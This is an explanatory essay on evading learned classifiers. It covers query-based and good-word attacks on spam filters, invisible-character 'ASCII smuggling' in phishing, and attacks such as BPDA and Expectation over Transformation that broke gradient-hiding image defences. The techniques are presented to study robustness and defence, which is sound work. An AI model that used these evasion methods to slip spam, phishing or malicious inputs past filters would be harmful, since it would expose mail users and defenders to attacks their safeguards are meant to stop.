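# Evading classifiers that learn: can a fixed method of concealment survive an adaptive adversary?

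## What evasion is and what the question asks

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class. For example, it may label a message as spam or legitimate mail, or a file as malicious or harmless software. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong class. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, dates back to 2004, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of its first decade. In that year and soon after, two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes in wording would get spam past simple filters and leave the message readable.

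Someone trying to evade a classifier and the classifier's owner can each adapt to the other. A spammer, for example, can study a spam filter, and the filter's owner can collect the spammer's messages and retrain the filter on them. The question is whether a fixed method of concealment can keep working after the classifier's owner has studied it.

### A mail filter and its two errors

Suppose a mail filter scores each message by its words. "Prize" adds 3 points, "free" adds 2, "claim" adds 1, and "meeting" subtracts 2. The words are the filter's features, the measurable properties of an input that it uses to make a decision, and the points are their weights. The owner sets a decision threshold of 6 points, and any message that reaches it goes to the spam folder. "Claim your free prize" scores exactly 6, so it goes to spam. A school's letter about a raffle with free entry and a prize scores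 5, so it reaches the parents.

Now the spammer writes "pr1ze". The filter assigns no points to that string, so the score falls to 3 and the message arrives. This is a false negative, an input that the classifier should flag but passes. The owner could catch it by lowering the threshold to 3, but then the school's letter would also go to the spam folder, which would be a false positive, an input that the classifier should pass but flags.

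False positives limit how strict any detector can be, especially when malicious inputs are rare. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that catches every malicious file and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real find. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that security applications need very low rates of both errors at once, and that trying to achieve this leaves models more open to attack. An evader only has to make his input look enough like harmless ones that flagging everything similar would raise more false alarms than the detector's owner can tolerate.

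### Poisoning, adversarial examples and the threat model

Poisoning is a different attack, in which the attacker corrupts the data the classifier learns from, so the classifier is already flawed when training ends. A spammer poisons a filter if he opens a thousand accounts and marks his own messages "not spam", hoping the mail provider will train on those marks. If he misspells "prize" to get past the filter, he is evading it, because he changes only the message. The distinction blurs a little in practice, since a filter that retrains on incoming mail will eventually train on earlier evasions.

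Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, meaning an input changed, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. The emphasis on slight changes comes from 2014 work on image classifiers, which aimed to find out how unstable those models were. Biggio and Roli regard the idea that adversarial examples must be minimal as the main misconception about evasion. Someone who wants to get past a filter has no reason to stop just under the threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) points out that the filter's owner can defeat such an attack by moving the threshold a little. It is better for the attacker to use all the changes allowed and get a score as far below the threshold as possible.

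The size of that budget is part of the threat model, which states what the adversary knows, what it may change and what resources it has. Biggio and Roli list four things an adversary may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters (in the mail filter, the weights). An attacker with white-box access has all four, while one with black-box access sees only the classifier's answers. Many practical cases fall in between. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses the term "translucent-box" for one of these, in which the attacker knows the design, the training process and the defence but not the exact parameters. Attackers rarely know nothing at all, since anyone who attacks a spam filter knows its purpose and that words probably matter.

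Some black-box systems reveal more than others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that return a numerical score for each possible answer from those that return only the answer. The scores help an attacker considerably, because they show whether a change helped even when the answer stayed the same. The number of queries also matters, since each one takes time and may attract notice. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

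Attackers are also limited in how much they can change. A spammer can alter only so many words before nobody understands the offer, and malware must still work after it is modified. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker can add content to a PDF file but can't feasibly remove it, and that one addition may shift several features at once. Because evasion depends so much on how much change is possible, Biggio and Roli want a classifier's performance plotted against the amount of change the attacker may make. A classifier that performs better than another when nobody attacks it may perform worse once the attacker can make changes.

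### What an attacker learns from a gradient

Write g(x) for the filter's score on a message x, minus the threshold, so that the filter flags x whenever g(x) is zero or more. Biggio and colleagues express evasion as an optimisation problem. Starting from the original message x₀, the attacker looks for the x that

minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how far the new message is from the old one and d_max is the most change the attacker can afford.

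The gradient of g lists how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes. For a filter that adds up points, the gradient is the list of weights. A spammer who has that list and can make only one change knows that disguising "prize" (3 points) lowers the score more than adding "meeting" (2 points). In a neural network the slopes differ from one input to the next, so the attacker works in steps. He computes the gradient at the current input and changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score. If this takes the input beyond d_max, he moves it back to that limit. He repeats this until the score stops falling.

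The procedure can stall where the classifier's score barely changes, far from any real message. The classifier had no training data there, so its score means little. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the search towards known legitimate samples. This term usually means the attacker must make more changes, but the result looks more like the inputs that the classifier's owner least wants to flag.

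A classifier that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another that uses its gradient. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested their own nonlinear PDF malware detector with the most aggressive evasion they could think of, and it worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They guessed that the detector was safe because its features lay behind a mathematical transformation that was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli explain that the rate was low because the attack was suited to linear classifiers. An attacker facing a nonlinear classifier doesn't need to invert anything, because the gradient already shows which features to change. Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

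Withholding the gradient does not rule out evasion either. If the system returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and seeing how the score moves. If it returns only class labels, he can test inputs to trace the boundary between the classes. He can also train a substitute classifier on similar data, use its gradients to craft inputs, and send them to the target. Such inputs often work on both classifiers, a property researchers call transferability.

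### Who hides, and what stays fixed

Concealment plays two roles in this contest. An evader hides what an input is: the spam passes for a letter, the malware for an ordinary program. A defender hides how the classifier works, by keeping the weights secret, say, or by building the model so that its gradient is useless. An adaptive adversary is an opponent who studies the method used against them and designs a response to it, and which side fills that part depends on who is hiding. When a spammer disguises mail, the adaptive adversary is the filter's owner. When the owner conceals the filter, it is the spammer. (Some authors use the word more narrowly. In Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, an "adaptive black-box" attack is one in which the attacker chooses his own queries to the target and trains a substitute model on the answers.)

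"Fixed" needs the same care, because three different things can stay the same.

Fixed concealment here means a procedure that does not change after the other side has seen it, such as a program that swaps letters for similar-looking digits, or a filter that blurs each picture before classifying it.

A key is a secret random value that the procedure takes as input. The spammer's program might use a key to pick which letters to swap. The key's owner can change it every hour and still use the same public procedure for years.

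A released item is one that nobody can recall, such as a delivered message, a photograph copied across the web, or a model whose weights strangers have downloaded. A new key protects only items released later. This hardly matters for spam, which has served its purpose once somebody reads it. It matters much more for a photograph, which has to get past every classifier that anyone builds later.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

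The distinction between procedure and key comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy could capture it without harm. By secrecy he meant that of the tables, code books and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. He argued that a secret shared by too many people is at risk in every engagement, even if nobody is suspected of treachery. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, with everything else treated as public knowledge.

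Kerckhoffs also answered an objection that still comes up. Some officers held that field orders need to stay secret for three or four hours at most, so a weak cipher would do, especially if they could change the key at will. He replied that messages often matter beyond the day they are sent, as when the commander of a besieged town writes to the army coming to relieve him. Also, an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message under the same key. He thought it essential to be able to change the key, but unwise to count on doing so in the middle of a long campaign.

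The principle also applies to classifiers, though imperfectly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adopts it for defences in machine learning, but allows a defender to keep something secret if the defender can justify the secret, can efficiently generate a new one if it leaks, and can ensure that an adversary who queries the system learns nothing about it. Trained weights seem a poor key by that standard, because retraining is slow, every answer reveals a little about them, and an attack built on a substitute model may work on the new weights as well as it did on the old. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) accepts that a defender may keep some parts of a system secret, but holds that any convincing threat model lets the attacker at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries.

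The comparison with ciphers fits an evader even less well. Everyone can know that a message is in cipher, as long as they can't read it. Kerckhoffs distinguished ciphers from the older art of writing so that nobody suspects a secret. He recalled a seventeenth-century English poisoning trial in which Francis Bacon held it against the accused earl that he wrote to his friends in cipher. An evader is in the same position as the earl, because even if a key keeps the content safe, the classifier can flag a recognisable disguise.

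### The last move, and what "survive" means

Biggio and Roli describe what usually happens as a reactive arms race, in which the attacker analyses the defence and crafts an attack, then the defender analyses the attack and builds a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. Each side tends to look strong just after its own move, so a claim that a disguise beats a detector means little without knowing which came first and whether its maker could respond to the other. Designers can try to get ahead by simulating the attacker's response before deployment, and under certain conditions game theory yields an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. But a fixed method of concealment does not change in response to new countermeasures, and an item cannot be changed after its release.

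Tests often get this order wrong. If a researcher tests a new defence on a stored collection of old attacks, the defence has moved last, against attackers who didn't know about it. Nasr and colleagues object to this practice. They want the attacker to know the design, change strategy in response and have plenty of computing power.

A method of concealment survives if it still works after the opponent has read its description and made a reasonable effort to defeat it. When a defender is hiding, survival is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the result he wants. What counts as reasonable effort is debatable, but some cases are clear. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* does not consider a defence more robust if it only lengthens an attack from one second to ten. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if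 a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day, whereas breaking a good cipher would take centuries of computing. When an evader is hiding, the false positives the opponent must accept also count as part of the effort. A filter that catches every disguised message along with a tenth of the legitimate mail has not defeated the disguise, because no owner would leave it switched on.

This is a stricter test than most concealment faces. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and treats white-box access mainly as a way to test against the worst case. It also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords). Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, without computing any gradients. We can't tell from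 that whether the same tricks would have kept working against an owner who tried to stop them.

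## Spam filters and disguised spam

### How word scores add up

Early research on disguised spam mostly dealt with naive Bayes filters, then the standard kind. A naive Bayes filter scores words much like the toy filter that gave "prize" 3 points, but it gets the scores by counting words in mail that people have already sorted. If "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, its score is the natural logarithm of 20/1, or about 3. A word that is more common in legitimate mail gets a negative score.

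To judge a message x, the filter adds the scores together:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)].

The left side is the log odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right depends on how much of all incoming mail is spam, and the sum runs over the message's features xᵢ. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. "Free" and "prize" often appear together, so the second adds little information to the first, but the filter counts both in full. This assumption is crude, but it makes the filter quick to train, and the filter works well on ordinary mail. But a spammer can cancel out a word typical of spam by adding enough words typical of legitimate mail.

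### A game between spammer and filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) uses naive Bayes to study spam filtering as a game. In its experiments, the filter's owner gains 1 point for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message that the filter flags. When that last penalty is 10, flagging a message instead of passing it leaves the owner 2 points better off if it is spam and 11 points worse off if it isn't, so the filter should flag it only when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. When the penalty is 1,000, the odds must exceed about 500 to 1. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and nothing for a blocked one, and he loses 1 point for each word he adds or replaces.

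Game theorists would usually look for an equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists if every change to a message either carries a penalty of 1 or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing how likely every possible message is, and the computation is generally intractable. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly. Dalvi and colleagues therefore let the players take turns. The owner trains a plain filter on untouched mail, the spammer finds the best disguise against it, and the owner responds to that disguise.

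The spammer wants the altered version of his message that gets past the plain filter at the lowest cost, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. Suppose his message scores 3.0 above the threshold, and he can add three words that score −2.0, −1.5 and −1.0, each at a cost of 1. No single word is enough, but the first two together lower the score by 3.5, which puts the message 0.5 below the threshold. The disguise is worth its cost of 2 because getting the message through gains him 20. If a message needed 25 words, the cost would exceed the gain, and he would send it unchanged.

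The owner can work backwards from this. When a message x′ arrives, the new filter looks for all the messages that a spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up how likely each of them is:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

Here A(x) is the message the spammer sends when he starts from x. The sum includes x′ itself if he would have sent it unaltered. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, because legitimate senders don't disguise anything.

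Suppose each of the two added words in the example occurs in 1% of spam. Among spam, the original message is then nearly 10,000 times as common as a version that contains both words by chance. The plain filter uses only the probability of the rare version. The new filter adds the probability of the original, which raises the log odds by about 9, so a message that was 0.5 below the threshold is far above it.

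The same reasoning clears some legitimate mail. If a message scores above the old threshold but a spammer could easily have disguised it, the new filter treats it as legitimate, on the grounds that a spammer would have done so. Dalvi and colleagues found that this reduced false positives. Taken literally, though, the formula also lets through the crudest spam if the sender hasn't disguised it.

One experiment compared a plain naive Bayes filter with an adversary-aware one on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the plain filter missed 94 spam messages when none were disguised. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the plain filter missed all 481 and the adversary-aware filter missed 93. The adversary-aware filter flagged no legitimate messages,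 whereas the plain filter had flagged two. In another test, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The plain filter then missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

All of these results assume that the spammer doesn't know the filter has adapted. He designs his disguise against plain naive Bayes, while the filter's owner knows the spammer's costs, payoffs and method. This is a fair test of a fixed disguise, and adding words clearly fails it. The results are much weaker evidence of how the new filter would do against a spammer who had studied it.

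### Why repeated play never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the filter's classifications and disguises his next messages against that model, and then the owner adapts the filter again. The spammer's model is a simplification, because the filter is no longer naive Bayes, but they found that it performed almost as well as the real filter. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. When the spammer could add words, however, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the owner's payoff kept alternating between two values.

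This is because the useful words kept changing. Suppose "meeting" is one of the best words to add. The spammer puts it in most of his messages, so it becomes common in spam and the next model no longer gives it a good score. Once he switches to other words, "meeting" again appears mainly in legitimate mail, so its score recovers and he goes back to it.

The filter stopped treating "meeting" as a sign of spam only because the spammer had stopped using it. If he had kept to one list, the filter would have gone on treating those words as signs of spam. The list therefore works something like a key that the spammer has to keep replacing. Whether that is practical depends on how easily he can find a new one.

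### Learning a filter from its answers

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows every word's score. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek considered this unrealistic and asked what he could learn only from seeing whether the filter blocks a message. He can open an account with the mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive.

He starts with two messages, the spam he would like to send, which the filter blocks, and any legitimate message that gets through. He treats the legitimate message as a heavily altered version of his spam, in which every word that differs counts as one change. Then he reduces the number of changes in two ways:

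1. He undoes each change in turn, and restores it only if the filter then blocks the message.
2. He tries to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single new one.

The spammer repeats both steps until neither produces a message that passes the filter. Lowd and Meek prove that his final message has at most twice as many changes as the disguise with the fewest. If a disguise existed with fewer than half as many changes as his, its most useful change would lower the score by more than the two least useful changes in his message combined. He could have swapped those two for that one, so he wouldn't have stopped.

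This works for any linear filter, meaning one that adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words, so the search remains feasible for a large vocabulary. The spammer can find a disguise that changes little of his message without learning all the weights, or even which words affect the verdict. Lowd and Meek show that working out whether a given word ever affects it can be computationally intractable. If the features are quantities that he can vary smoothly, he can estimate the weights by changing one feature at a time and seeing how far he must move it before the verdict flips.

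To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them together to best separate the two classes. They set both to flag 10% of legitimate mail, though they thought inconsistent labelling inflated this figure. They then ran the search 1,000 times for each filter with each of three lists of English words that the spammer might try. The median results were as follows.

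| Words the spammer could try | Filter | Words changed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

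More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. In those runs the spammer never found two messages that differed by one word and got opposite verdicts, because he could change only the message body and other features mattered too much. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

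Tens of thousands of test messages are a lot for one disguised email, so it makes more sense for a spammer to look for words that will help all his messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many of these words he would have to add to each message to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Against a naive Bayes filter, 59 words were enough if he took them from a list made with about 3,000 test messages. With about 62,000 tests, he could pick out the best words and needed only 29. Against a maximum entropy filter, which made fewer errors on undisguised mail, he needed only 9 after a similar search. Lowd and Meek suggested that 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for someone who wanted to send 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts.

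The attack worked even when the spammer couldn't test messages on the filter. The spammer could instead choose words that were common in public collections of news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. With the best choice of collection, 112 words were enough against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter. Random dictionary words, however, made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used them so often as padding that the filters had learned to associate them with spam.

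### What retraining achieves

Lowd and Meek considered several ways for the filter's owner to respond. The filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can hide them in ordinary paragraphs copied from the web. It could give some wrong answers at random, as randomised classifiers do, but the spammer can send more tests and average out the errors. The owner would also be misfiling mail on purpose. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective.

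In their experiment, good-word attacks made the original naive Bayes filter block 63% to 87% less spam and the original maximum entropy filter block more than 99% less. They then retrained each filter with 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam contained added words, and gave these messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked disguised spam about as well as the originals had blocked undisguised spam, and they did no worse than the originals on undisguised spam.

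This is good evidence against a fixed word list, but the spammer in the experiment didn't look for new words after the owner retrained the filter. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. In their other paper, they leave open whether what a spammer learns about a filter today will help against it tomorrow if it is retrained often.

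In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik called retraining a weak solution. Spammers evade filters quickly, while the filter's owner needs many newly labelled messages for each retraining, and labelling is expensive. If the owner crowdsources the labels, some people may mislabel messages on purpose, which is a form of poisoning.

### Substituting one word for another

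Li and Vorobeychik were mainly interested in a different problem, which arises because owners usually simplify their filters by dropping features. A filter trained on thousands of words can overfit, learning accidents of its training data, so owners normally keep only the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail. But if the filter checks for "money" and not "cash", the spammer can write "cash". He can also misspell "clearance" as "claerance", which readers will still understand.

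Earlier models overestimated how hard it is for a spammer to replace words with synonyms. Lowd and Meek's model penalizes every change to his original wording, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as removing one word and adding another, even though the offer hasn't changed. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable words and let the spammer swap them within a group. This lowered his total penalty considerably, and larger groups lowered it further.

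They then trained four kinds of classifier on emails from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company mail, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. With no attacker, the error rate typically reached its minimum at some number of words, and conventional practice would be to stop adding words there. When a spammer could respond, the best number tended to be higher. Evasion could also account for most of the remaining errors when there was a lot of spam.

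One remedy they tested was to treat each group of equivalent words as a single feature, so that "cash" counts the same as "money". This often worked better than earlier methods based on game theory on the Enron mail, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. They also developed a more general method, which chooses the filter's weights by calculating how each of many different spammers would respond to them. It outperformed the alternatives on all three datasets, and it used more features when the spammer could send more test messages. Grouping covers only the substitutions that the filter's owner knows about, so a new way to write "money" isn't covered until somebody adds it to a group.

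### How deployed filters keep up

Large mail providers avoid some of the labelling work by learning from their users. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) describes filters that learn when people mark a message as spam or show that they want a sender's mail. The filters also use the sender's internet address, domain and authentication, which a spammer can't change by adding words. Microsoft introduced a language model to detect phishing in April 2025. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* (Cohen, 2025) reports that the model "progressively learns" from thousands of real attempts. Neither company's account states how often its filters are retrained, so we can't compare how quickly they and the spammers adapt.

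More capable models still need recent examples of spam. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested whether large language models could detect spam text messages without frequent retraining. Their performance dropped sharply on the latest spam, but including a few examples in the prompts used for fine-tuning (further training on the task) helped them adapt.

Microsoft (2026) found a phishing campaign that used invisible characters to split words such as "funding", so that a filter might read "fun" and "ding" while the recipient saw the whole word. According to The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling, and how is it helping spammers bypass AI email filters?* (2026), Microsoft's daily detections of such characters jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million on one day in February 2026. They reached 2.5 million within four days and fell sharply in mid-May. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now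 being used to split the word 'funding' in spam* describes the campaign as a failure. The daily figures count only what Microsoft detected, so they don't show how much got through.

The trick is easy to undo once a filter's owner knows about it. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that Microsoft advises stripping out the invisible characters before the filter processes the message. This has the same effect as grouping equivalent words, because every split version becomes "funding" again. The email marketing company ActiveCampaign told ITPro that its own systems classified disguised messages the same way as plain ones and treated heavy use of the characters as suspicious in itself. Ordinary senders have little reason to put invisible characters inside words, so an owner can flag them without many false positives. Good words are harder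 to deal with because legitimate mail is full of them.

Frequent updates can also cause false positives. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that for two days in April 2025, a Microsoft machine-learning model flagged legitimate emails from Adobe because they resembled spam. The day after that problem ended, a model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's business mail service, began marking messages from Gmail accounts as spam, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). HEAL Security's *Microsoft Exchange Online Flagging Gmail Emails as Spam* says that Microsoft went back to the previous model on 1 May. In doing so, it presumably lost whatever the newer model had learned about recent spam.

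## Image classifiers that hid their gradients

A spam filter's owner can retrain it on yesterday's spam, but researchers who wanted to protect image classifiers mostly aimed for a method they could publish once and that would still work against attackers who had read about it. Here the defender does the hiding, and the attacker is the adaptive adversary.

The attacker's usual tool is the stepwise gradient search, called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For pictures, the attacker is often limited in how much any one pixel can change. A common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image, and the altered picture looks the same as the original. PGD uses the gradient to choose each change, so one way to stop it is to make the gradient useless.

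Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, was an early defence of this kind, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it. In 2017 they also evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The attack that bears their names doesn't set a limit on changes in advance. It looks for the altered picture x′ that

maximises L(x′, y) − λ·‖x′ − x‖,

where x is the original picture, y is its correct label, L grows as the classifier does worse on that label, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. The attacker tries different values of λ to find the smallest change that works. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, hardly any designers at that time had tested their defences against attacks tailored to them.

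### A step with no slope

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described three ways a defence can hide its gradient, and an attack to overcome each. The simplest, which they call gradient shattering, is to pass the image through a step that has no usable gradient.

Suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel with brightness x. It rounds x to the nearest tenth, computes

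score = 2·round(x) − 0.9,

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A pixel at 0.44 rounds to 0.4, so the score is −0.1 and the answer is "dog". At 0.43 or 0.445 the rounded value is still 0.4, so the slope is zero and a gradient search has no reason to move either way. But a pixel at 0.46 rounds to 0.5. The score becomes 0.1 and the answer changes to "cat", although the pixel has moved by only 0.02.

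The attacker can find which way to move x by ignoring the rounding. The score would then be 2x − 0.9, which has a slope of 2, so he should raise x. He moves it to 0.46 and runs the real classifier, with its rounding, and the answer changes.

Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. A neural network runs forwards to compute an answer and backwards to compute a gradient. The attacker keeps the whole defence in the forward pass, and in the backward pass he replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in. If g is the awkward step, f is the rest of the classifier, and g(x) is close to x, then

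∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

Many defences clean up a picture before classifying it. The cleaned picture has to stay close to the original or the classifier would do badly on ordinary pictures, so "no change" is a good stand-in for the clean-up step when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the search may take longer, but it still succeeds. Using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes works much worse. It failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

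Guo and colleagues proposed several defences that transformed pictures before classification. One of their baselines rounded brightness to fewer levels, while other defences compressed the picture as a JPEG or rebuilt it from patches of clean pictures. The strongest kept accuracy above 60% in their own tests, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero. Another defence, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Each digit flips abruptly as the pixel gets brighter, so Athalye and colleagues used a gradually rising ramp as the stand-in. The classifier was 50% accurate under its designers' own attack and 0% accurate under the attack with the ramp.

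### Random changes as a key

Some defences make a random change each time they classify a picture. The gradient therefore varies between runs, and a single run can mislead the attacker. Suppose that over four runs the slope for one pixel is 3, −1, 2 and 0. An attacker who saw only the second run would darken the pixel, but the average is 1, so he should brighten it.

Averaging works because the gradient of the average score is the average of the gradients:

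∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

where t is the random change and t₁ to tₙ are n samples of it. Researchers call this Expectation over Transformation. It takes surprisingly few samples. One defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switched off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only with an attack that took a single step. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step gave a useful gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

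Xie and colleagues defended a classifier by resizing each picture at random and placing it at a random position in a larger frame. They tested it against an attack that used a small set of fixed sizes and positions, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate. They considered a stronger attack, using many more sizes and positions, "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by sampling sizes and positions, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten trials.

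These defences draw new random values for every picture, and the attacker knows how the defence draws them but not which values it will draw. The values resemble a cipher's key in this respect, but changing a key makes the cipher's output unrecognisable, while a classifier must still label an ordinary picture correctly under nearly all values. Its behaviour therefore can't vary much with the values, so one altered picture can fool it under almost all of them.

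### Gradients lost in a long computation

A defence can also repair a picture through many small corrections before classifying it. To compute the gradient, the attacker has to multiply the slopes of all these corrections. With twenty corrections, the product is about one millionth if each slope is 0.5, and about a million if each is 2. A gradient that small or that large is useless for choosing the attack's next step.

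The attacker can avoid this by searching only among pictures that need no repair. For example, a defence might move any point, by small corrections, onto the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The attacker writes each point on the circle as x = (cos z, sin z), where z is its angle. The defence leaves these points alone, so he can compute the gradient with respect to z without going through the corrections. In general, if g is the repair, he needs a smooth function h for which g(h(z)) = h(z), and he then searches over z.

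Defense-GAN, a defence tested on handwritten digits, replaced each incoming picture with the closest one that a digit-generating neural network could produce. Athalye and colleagues found that this network could itself produce pictures that looked like one digit but that the classifier read as another. A perfect search for the closest picture would have returned these unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search was imprecise, so it altered them and the attack failed. A second attack, which used a stand-in for the search, worked on 45% of pictures. The defence's remaining protection came from the imprecision of its search, so a more accurate version would presumably be easier to fool.

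### The defences at one conference

At the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, nine accepted defences claimed to withstand white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly, while staying within the limits that the designers had set for attackers.

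| Defence | What it does | How it hides the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns brightness into ones and zeros | Step with no slope | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the picture | Step with no slope, sometimes random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures by their distance from similar ones | Step with no slope | 5% |
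| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one | Long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a generated one | Long computation | 55% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the defences used different sets of pictures. Defense-GAN's 55% looks less impressive because it was measured on handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than photographs. Attackers hardly needed to adapt to beat the detector in the third row. Even when they didn't know about it, it missed adversarial examples that the original classifier got wrong with high confidence.

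The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, the practice of training a classifier on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either.

### Signs of a hidden gradient

A designer may hide a gradient without meaning to. The designers of thermometer encoding, for instance, wanted to make the network respond less linearly. Athalye and colleagues therefore list results that should make anyone suspicious of a defence:

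- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker knows more.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on changes, when the attacker could simply replace the whole picture.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Random changes turn up adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.

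The rounding classifier shows the last three. A gradient search that starts from 0.44 and uses the true slope never moves, however much change the attacker allows. But about a third of random values within 0.031 of 0.44 are above 0.45, and these change the answer.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign in its designers' own results. Combined with adversarial training, it was 80% accurate under their white-box attack, but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples made on a different classifier. They should have concluded from that gap alone that the white-box attack wasn't working properly. However, a defence can hide its gradients without showing any of the signs.

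### Why thirteen adaptive tests failed

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that designers tested about a third of new defences against adaptive attacks in 2018, and nearly all of them by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from the leading machine learning conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and broke every one. Most were no more accurate under attack than a classifier without the defence. The researchers told all the designers in advance, and all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

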